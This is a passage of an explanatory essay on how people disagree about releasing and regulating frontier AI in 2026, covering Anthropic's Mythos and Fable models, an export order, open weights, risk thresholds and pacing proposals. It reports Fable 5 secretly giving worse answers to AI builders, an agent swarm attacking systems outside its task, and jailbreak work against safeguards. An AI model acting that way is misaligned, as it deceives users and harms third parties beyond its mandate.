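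On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, is the same underlying model with safeguards. Anthropic described filters that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

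Anthropic now considered its safeguards strong enough. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, but it hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them.

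Marcus saw the release as confirmation of his view. He pointed out that the world hadn't ended, that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply, and that two months after its warning the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and started selling. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, so a release in June was also to be expected if Anthropic's account was true. Selling the unfiltered version to everyone would have been much stronger evidence for Marcus's view.

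*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to people building advanced AI, without their knowledge. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon changed the model so that users would know. The episode gave Anthropic's critics a new reason to suspect that its restrictions served its business, though it had no bearing on whether Mythos could break into computers.

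### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A Reuters report on the letter, published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models.

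The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which had warned about Mythos in April, argued that the government was overreacting. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order.

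Anthropic's two positions are consistent because they concern different products. In April it worried about a model without strong safeguards, and in June it defended one that had them. So the claim "this model is too dangerous to release" is incomplete unless it specifies which version, to whom, and with what safeguards. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about release because one is thinking of Mythos 5 and the other of Fable 5.

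The government published much less of its evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and that the government assesses frontier models independently. He didn't describe the results. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick never explained in his letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Khlaaf had complained in April that nobody could check Anthropic's claims, and in June Anthropic could make much the same complaint about the government.

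On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in its talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick refers to the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests he thought they had become safer. Anthropic maintained that the technique had only exposed routine defensive work. An official can therefore remember the episode as a threat that got a dangerous product fixed, and Anthropic as a misunderstanding that cut off its customers for nearly three weeks.

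A person could also think that Fable 5 was dangerous and that the order was improper. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, partly because the Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

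### Whether defenders got a head start

Restricting Mythos was supposed to let defenders fix flaws before attackers could use them. The rise in recorded flaws that spring suggests that defenders were finding many more, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws they fixed or how many were used by attackers. Fixing flaws was always going to take longer than finding them. Contractors check the most serious reports by hand so that maintainers don't receive more than they can handle, and Carlini and colleagues said that up to 135 days might pass between reporting a flaw and publishing its details.

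In October Anthropic widened access again, offering its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers. Because the restriction has loosened in steps instead of ending on one date, its effect is harder to measure.

Even a steep rise in losses from cybercrime would be weak evidence about the harm done by models that break into software. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. But many panellists expected AI to raise losses mainly through deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages.

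### What forecasters made of it

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel between 19 May and 10 June, after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview but before the government's order. It asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median expert also gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

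Panellists drew opposite lessons from Anthropic's decision about Mythos. Those who expected an early restriction thought the decision showed that AI had reached a dangerous level of ability, so governments would soon have to act. Those who expected a late one thought governments wouldn't need to, because companies were restraining themselves. Both groups could be right about Mythos, since they differed over what governments do when a company has already been careful.

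The order of 12 June fell just outside the question's scope, because Anthropic had already released the models. It is some evidence against the idea that voluntary restraint keeps governments away. But the panellists who expected a late restriction had also said that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release, which is roughly what happened.

OpenAI's next release was even harder to classify. Before releasing GPT-5.6 widely, it showed the model to the government and gave early access to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown, which doesn't name the company, describes this as a response to the government's request. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another article from The Batch's publisher, calls the preview "government-mandated". The preview is a good example for the panellists who trusted voluntary restraint if it was requested, but for their opponents if it was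 ordered. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the government can limit their models if they don't follow its voluntary procedure, so a request may not differ much from an order. It would be a clearer test if a company refused to show the government a powerful model and released it anyway.

### What a quiet release leaves open

Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July. If people use it for years without anyone tracing a serious attack to it, Marcus could say it was never dangerous, and Anthropic could say the safeguards worked. A quiet outcome is nearly certain on either view, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, much as it was for Omar when ten releases passed without a disaster.

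Records of failed attacks would be more informative. If the safeguards matter, some of the people who get past them should be able to get help that weaker models can't give. Amazon's researchers got past them and found nothing special, but their technique was too narrow to show what a universal jailbreak would make possible. Anthropic keeps business customers' Fable traffic for 30 days to detect misuse, and could publish how often it catches serious attempts. But outsiders would have to trust its count, which is what Khlaaf objected to.

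### The letter on open weights

Anthropic could release Fable 5 with filters because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. With an open-weight release, users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model, so the same compromise isn't available.

In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred others signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Scott Alexander, who wrote the scissor story, discusses the letter in *Open Questions On Open Weights* on Astral Codex Ten. Supporters of open weights argue that criminals will get these models anyway, so everyone else should be able to use them for defense. Alexander also sees an argument from freedom, because users can really own only open-weight models, and people who depend on a few companies' models may end up more like serfs than free farmers. But nobody can stop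 a user from using an open-weight model for hacking or terrorism.

Anthropic didn't sign, but it issued a statement supporting open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander calls this ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to become dangerously good at hacking within a year, and as far as he could tell, the statement didn't address what should happen then.

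Hardly anyone has openly opposed open weights. Some officials in the Trump administration lean against them because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but haven't asked for a complete ban. According to Alexander, some supporters of open weights suspect that people worried about AI takeover are behind the opposition, though most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral.

Alexander is neutral too, and thinks that several questions are still unsettled:

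- **How much warning will there be?** The best open-weight models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones. Alexander thinks that would be long enough to prepare for an AI takeover, if the companies ahead had learned to control their own models. At present, he says, nobody has.
- **Can defenders keep up with hackers?** He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage, after which governments will ban open weights. If defenders using AI prevent this, he will be shocked, but he wants them to have the chance to try.
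- **Will the first biological attack be small?** In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero. Alexander therefore expects AI to make such attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic, which would give governments time to react. He accepts that this could fail, because attacks are so rare that AI might go from doubling their effect to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone tries one.

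The question about hackers may get an answer soon if the industry is right about how quickly open-weight models are improving, because no company will be able to filter what people do with those models.

### What would tell the readings apart

Tests have settled what Mythos Preview could do to a poorly defended network, and that it was far better than earlier models at building exploits. They haven't settled how much harm an unrestricted release would have caused, or whether the delay was worth its cost to everyone who went without the model. In September 2026, AI Now Institute's *Related Press* quoted Khlaaf as saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Claims about a release should meet the same standard, and better evidence could settle at least some of them:

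| What happened | One reading | The other reading | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview | The danger was real | The danger was publicity | Independent attacks on well-defended test networks |
| Recorded flaws more than doubled | New models find more | People are searching harder | Old and new models searching the same code on the same budget |
| The government dropped its order after a new filter | It forced a real improvement | It had overreacted | Publication of its own assessment of the risks |
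| No disaster follows Fable 5 | It was never dangerous | The safeguards worked | What people achieve when they get past the safeguards |
| No wave of attacks follows an equally able open-weight model | Such models were never dangerous | Defenders fixed the flaws in time | The same model attacking software as it stood in April 2026 |

Researchers could make the last comparison fairly cheaply by setting up old versions of common programs on an isolated network and seeing how many the open-weight model can break into. If it breaks into few, the sceptics were right about the danger. If it breaks into many of the old versions but few current ones, the head start was valuable.

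### The four marks

"This model is too dangerous to release" is at most a partial scissor statement by the marks from Alexander's story. Some people did find the answer obvious. The columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos a "terrifying warning sign", while Marcus asked "Is it that hard to see?" when describing the supposed publicity routine. But many informed people held views in between, including Epoch AI, which reached one conclusion about finding flaws and another about exploiting them.

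The claim also doesn't look harmless before people discuss it. It's an alarming thing to say about a product, and after GPT-2 most people who follow AI already knew it would start an argument.

The dispute most resembles a scissor statement when people accuse each other of bad faith. Marcus wrote that Anthropic had played the media "like a fiddle", and Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until outsiders have verified them. Supporters of open weights suspected a hidden campaign against them. Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position gains from a reputation for having the most powerful model. That incentive is a good reason to want independent tests, but we can't infer the results from it.

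The sides also shifted. Anthropic argued for restricting a model in April and against restricting one in June, and cybersecurity experts at firms such as Nvidia and Adobe supported Anthropic against the government. Part of the disagreement over Mythos and GPT-5.5 came from testing two versions, a simple misunderstanding of the kind that Alexander's narrator looked for and never found.

Nobody has tested whether knowing about scissor statements helps people argue about a release. Alexander, who knows the idea better than most, has stayed neutral on open weights. This is partly because he thinks a fight would use up political goodwill and fail anyway, but he also says the other side has a point.

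## When different probabilities lead to different policies

Sam and Clara, whose credences of 0.12% and 20% come from the 2023 study, would vote the same way on many policies. Whether they agree on a particular policy depends on its downsides and how much danger it removes.

Call the loss from a catastrophe L, and suppose a policy costs c and removes a share r of the risk. For someone with credence p, the policy prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth adopting when that is more than c, so the lowest credence at which it pays is:

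p > c / (r × L)

Suppose L is 1,000, in the same unit as the costs, and each policy removes a tenth of the risk. Then r × L is 100.

| Cost of the policy | Threshold | Sam, 0.12% | Clara, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 | 1% | Rejects | Accepts |
| 30 | 30% | Rejects | Rejects |

A duty to report accidents might resemble the first policy, and a long worldwide halt might resemble the third, though nobody has measured either cost. Sam and Clara disagree only about policies that cost between 0.12 and 20. They can agree on any policy outside that range without settling the probability.

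New evidence can shift the range of policy costs over which Sam and Clara disagree. After they learn of a finding that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, Sam's probability of catastrophe is 1.2% and Clara's is 71%. They now agree on adopting the policy that costs 1, but they disagree about the policy that costs 30, which both used to reject.

The size of L matters as much as p. If Sam counted all future generations and set L at a million, he would have to accept even the policy costing 30, because its threshold would be 0.03%. A sceptic who rejects expensive policies must therefore either set L lower or refuse to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

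### Disagreements about the policy itself

People also disagree about c and r, sometimes so much that the person with the lower credence supports a policy that the person with the higher credence rejects. Sam thinks a licence for training large models would cost 0.1 and remove a tenth of the risk, so his threshold is 0.1% and he accepts it. Clara thinks it would cost 3 and remove only a hundredth of the risk, because companies would move abroad. Her threshold is 30%, so she rejects it.

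If a policy makes catastrophe more likely, r is negative, and people who fear catastrophe more have more reason to oppose the policy. The AI safety writer who leaned towards releasing dangerous open-weight models reasoned this way, expecting openness to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

If a policy also has ordinary benefits worth b, the threshold falls to (c − b) / (r × L). When b is larger than c, the policy is worth adopting even for someone whose credence is zero.

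Two posts on LessWrong in November 2026 disagreed about how harmful it would be to stop AI development. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argued that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and that a society that stopped would very probably start again. The user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argued that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. wolajacy thought a pause would probably mean a long slump, because progress depends on heavy investment that would be hard to restart.

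Suppose both writers put the risk at 20%, thought a pause would halve it, and considered losing superintelligence forever as bad as a catastrophe. The pause would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of never restarting was below 10%. The writers could agree about the danger but disagree about the pause if one put that chance above 10% and the other put it below.

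### Steps that are hard to reverse

An open-weight release can't be undone, which gives people a reason to wait even when they expect it to go well. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 but also causes a loss of 50 if the model turns out to be dangerous. If the choice is now or never, a developer should release it unless the chance of danger is above 2%.

Now suppose a six-month test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the delay lowers the payoff by 0.1. For a developer who puts the chance of danger at 1%, releasing now is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average. Waiting is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, because the developer will probably still release the model and will avoid the loss if it is dangerous. Waiting is better for anyone who puts the chance of danger above about 0.2%, a tenth of the earlier threshold.

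In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument, using the example of building on wild land, that the prospect of learning more counts against taking an irreversible step. The strength of this argument depends on how much can be learned. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, the threshold for waiting doubles to about 0.4%, and if it can't detect the danger at all, waiting loses 0.1 and gains nothing. Omar, who thinks the danger begins above the level of any released model, would want to know what a test of today's models could reveal.

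The argument can also count against restrictions. If wolajacy is right that investors wouldn't come back, a pause is itself hard to reverse, and governments should hesitate before starting one.

### Who has to prove what

Often the evidence can't show which side of the threshold a model is on. Suppose everyone accepts a limit of 2%, but nobody can narrow the chance of danger further than between 0.1% and 5%. The model then stays unreleased if the developer has to prove that it is safe enough, but is released if the government has to prove that it is too dangerous.

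Many arguments about AI policy are really about this default. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project wants to prevent AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. That puts the burden of proof on developers. In the 2023 study, each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim, so each would have put the burden on the other.

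When a step is irreversible, there is good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take it, but this only helps if someone could meet that burden. Westover (2026) says in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If so, a reviewer would have to either refuse every such model or approve some on weak arguments.

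### Evidence and ignorance

A single probability hides how much a person doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026, Center for Security and Emerging Technology) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four could have one, since two are blank, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you saw had a star. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much you don't know.

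An expert's view then needs three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2023 study, whose starting medians were 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have had identical belief:

| | For catastrophe | Against it | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
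|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

With these numbers, the threshold rule divides the groups over the policy that costs 1 only if they use probability. If they use belief, both groups reject it. If they use plausibility, both accept it, along with the policy that costs 30. So the choice of measure determines whether ignorance counts in favour of caution, which is the same question as in the argument about the burden of proof.

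Lohn doesn't claim that the groups had these numbers, but thinks their stated reasons point to different levels of belief. The method can also give very different results when analysts combine opinions, which Lohn accepts is an important shortcoming. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. Asking experts how much they don't know still seems worthwhile, but a legislator who needs one number will have to choose among several.

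### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Two people can support the same policy because they disagree about what it will do. Suppose a law would require outside audits of the largest AI models, and the legislature would then decide whether to regulate those models strictly. Clara wants strict rules and is 80% sure that the audits will lead to them. Sam opposes strict rules and is 80% sure that the audits will find nothing and the legislature won't adopt them. If each values the outcome they want at +1 and the other outcome at −1, each expects 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 from the law, and both vote for it.

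The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". Economists usually assume that if everyone prefers one option, society should choose it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), Mongin objected that a shared preference carries little weight when it results from opposed beliefs and opposed values that happen to cancel out. If Sam and Clara agreed on any estimate of what the audits would find, at most one of them would still want the law.

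Such an agreement can break down as soon as the results arrive, because they will disappoint one of the two, who will then have a motive to attack the auditors. It can also break down earlier, over the details of the audit. Clara will want auditors who look for unlikely dangers, and Sam will want a short list of checks.

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a sturdier kind of agreement, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a particular decision or a modest rule without settling the principle behind it. For instance, three people may want to protect an endangered species, one because she thinks we owe it to nature, another because he wants a stable ecosystem and a third because she hopes for new medicines. Their reasons can all be right. Sam and Clara could agree on incident reports this way if he valued them for catching ordinary faults and she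 valued them as early warnings.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They proposed that two camps, divided much like the "ethics" and "safety" camps, should cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own perspectives. This is harder for Sam and Clara, who disagree about facts as well as priorities. A useful check is to ask each of them whether they would still support a policy if the other's forecast came true, and for the audits both would say no.

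### Commitments that wait for a trigger

A conditional commitment binds a company or government only if a stated capability appears. It can attract sceptics because they think it will probably never take effect, and because they can judge it by how high they would put the risk once the capability had appeared. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that by the end of 2030 testers would find an AI able to replicate itself and evade shutdown. Such a finding would raise this sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A policy with a threshold of 0.5% would therefore be unacceptable to this sceptic today but acceptable after the finding, so the two sides could agree now to adopt it if that happens. Blake, another sceptic, would refuse because the finding would raise Blake's estimate to only 0.22%.

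The dispute returns when someone has to decide whether the trigger has been met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve its successors. Someone would have to judge which models qualify. Amodei also wanted governments to have the power to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supported that power but thought contested judgement calls were unavoidable while the science of risk assessment was so weak.

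A trigger based on the amount of computation used in training is easier to verify, but people still argue about whether it measures danger at all. In October 2026 a draft bill circulating in Congress classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

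The trigger can also come too late. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may be weaker than you think. A sceptic who doubts there is a cliff may like that plan because it delays braking, and a worried person rejects it for that reason.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Publishing information costs little, so these policies have low thresholds. They also help people learn, which gives even a confident sceptic something in return.

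In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research. They also propose a cap, and roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

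Sam might accept the disclosure and reject the cap. But the disclosure would make a cap much easier to enforce, so he has some reason to oppose both. If a cap became law, companies would have a strong motive to argue about how their work is categorized. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research or as an improvement in its capabilities.

Incident reports raise a similar problem, because people can agree that something happened without agreeing on what it means. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He admitted that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over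 much of the internet. A mandatory report would give Sam and Clara the same account of the attack, but they would still disagree about how dangerous the next one could be.

### Liability and insurance

Under a liability rule, a company pays if its product does harm. Both sceptics and people worried about AI can find this attractive, because sceptics expect that companies will never have to pay, while worried people expect the threat of paying to make companies careful. Sacks preferred product liability to having officials approve models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Strict European liability rules of this kind start on 9 December 2026.

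Nobody could sue a company after human extinction, and even a smaller catastrophe could cost far more than the company owns. Suppose a company is worth 5 on the scale where a catastrophe costs 1,000. A precaution that costs 0.01 and removes a tenth of the risk is worth it for society at any credence above 0.01%. But the company's owners can lose only 5, so their threshold is 0.01 / (0.1 × 5), or 2%. If they share Sam's credence, they will skip the precaution, even though Sam thinks society should want it.

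Compulsory insurance could help, but somebody would have to set the premium, and Sam and Clara would disagree about it because they disagree about the probability. The fair premium for full cover would be 1.2 at Sam's credence and 200 at Clara's. Also, no insurer could pay out 1,000.

The disagreement about probability would also reach the courts. American negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is at fault if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. This is nearly the same rule as the threshold, so a judge would need to choose a value for p. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument for keeping liability alongside regulation because neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter limits than Amodei,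 agreed.

### Two Californian bills

California has tried both an expensive policy and a cheap one. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a computing threshold. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, describes its main duties and the fight over it. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was narrower:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
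|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care against critical harms | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Vetoed in September 2024 | Signed in September 2025 |

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, predicting that it would hold back innovation. OpenAI added that national security was a matter for the federal government. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that developers wouldn't build on open models that somebody might switch off. Representative Zoe Lofgren thought the bill addressed hypothetical dangers while neglecting present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, supported it more cautiously.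 Some advocates complained that amendments had weakened it too much.

Kohler identified three premises the sides disagreed on: whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether it would be better to regulate misuse. While the first is about how likely the danger is, the other two are about how much this particular bill would add.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it for a reason closer to the third. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A governor who shared Clara's view of the danger could have written the same message, though lobbying may also have influenced Newsom.

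Newsom then asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 followed much of that advice. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but industry groups objected that each state would write different rules, and OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

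Weakening a bill doesn't necessarily win over sceptics, because if its cost and benefit both fall by 90%, the threshold stays the same. SB 53 probably did have a lower threshold, since large AI companies were already writing safety plans and could publish them at little cost. But it lets each company decide what its own plan contains, so the disagreement about what counts as adequate safety continues inside the companies. The difference in cost also can't fully explain why the second bill succeeded, because a year of AI progress and an expert report came between the two.

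### The proposals to pace the frontier

The 2026 proposals to slow AI development won support from people with very different aims. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built.

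On 12 September Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Berkowitz noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest labs rarely agree on anything.

Some of the reasons Amodei gives for this change of mind concern credence, since AI had begun to speed up its own development and the swarm had attacked those computers. Others concern r. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He says current models have become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two would now remove much more of the risk.

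Others supported pacing for a reason that is hard to reconcile with this one. The subtitle of Rao (2026), *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Pacing cannot satisfy both accelerationists who expect it to speed AI up in the long run and people who want a lasting slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, called the support a "fragile consensus" and thought the main problem was that nobody knew what pacing meant.

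The agreement that did follow was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 29 September he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that called for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the "unbelievable growth" AI would bring, while Amodei spoke of "very real risks". Both could sign because the accord left open how seriously to take those risks and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

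On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and the waiting period. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

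Even the people most worried about AI disagree about policy. Amodei and Lifland both fear a catastrophe, but they disagree about what a short delay would achieve. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible and negotiate with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The AI Futures Project estimated that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

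### What the opponents objected to

Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs of the new duties, but that the duties would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses use. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.02% of $50 billion in revenue but 20% of $50 million. Rules can therefore favour large companies even if the danger is real and the people who propose them are sincere.

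Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because its share sale was still ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observed that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's summary of that article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic did postpone the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, but this is weak evidence of sacrifice, since Lifland reports a median estimate that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Sacks also has interests, as a venture capitalist whose industry funds startups.

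Karpf concluded almost the opposite of Sacks. He agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race and wanted governments to regulate the industry, with real penalties, because it couldn't be trusted to restrain itself. Westover also warned of regulatory capture, but feared that companies would continue to act dangerously with official approval. So all three critics distrusted rules shaped by AI companies, but only Sacks feared that the rules would be too strict.

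| Critic | Main objection | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, September | Fears about AI are becoming "a panic" | Credence |
| Sacks, October and November | Small companies can't afford the rules | Cost |
| Karpf | The industry can't police itself | Distrust |
| Westover | Nobody can write a convincing safety case | Effectiveness |
| Lifland | The slowdown would be too short | Effectiveness |
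| wolajacy | A pause might never end | Cost |

Only the first objection, from CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, is plainly about how likely the danger is. But these critics aren't a representative sample, and their stated reasons may understate how much their probability estimates matter. To someone who puts the risk at 0.12%, nearly any serious drawback of a policy looks too great, so a person who talks about drawbacks may mainly doubt the danger. The administration that Sacks advises also didn't oppose every restriction, since in June it had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

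In October Sacks wrote that some ideas in the draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", which makes the reason for his opposition easier to test than most people's. Congress could limit those ideas with a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53. If he then supported the bill, his objection was mostly about the cost to small companies. If he still opposed it, the next question would be how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.
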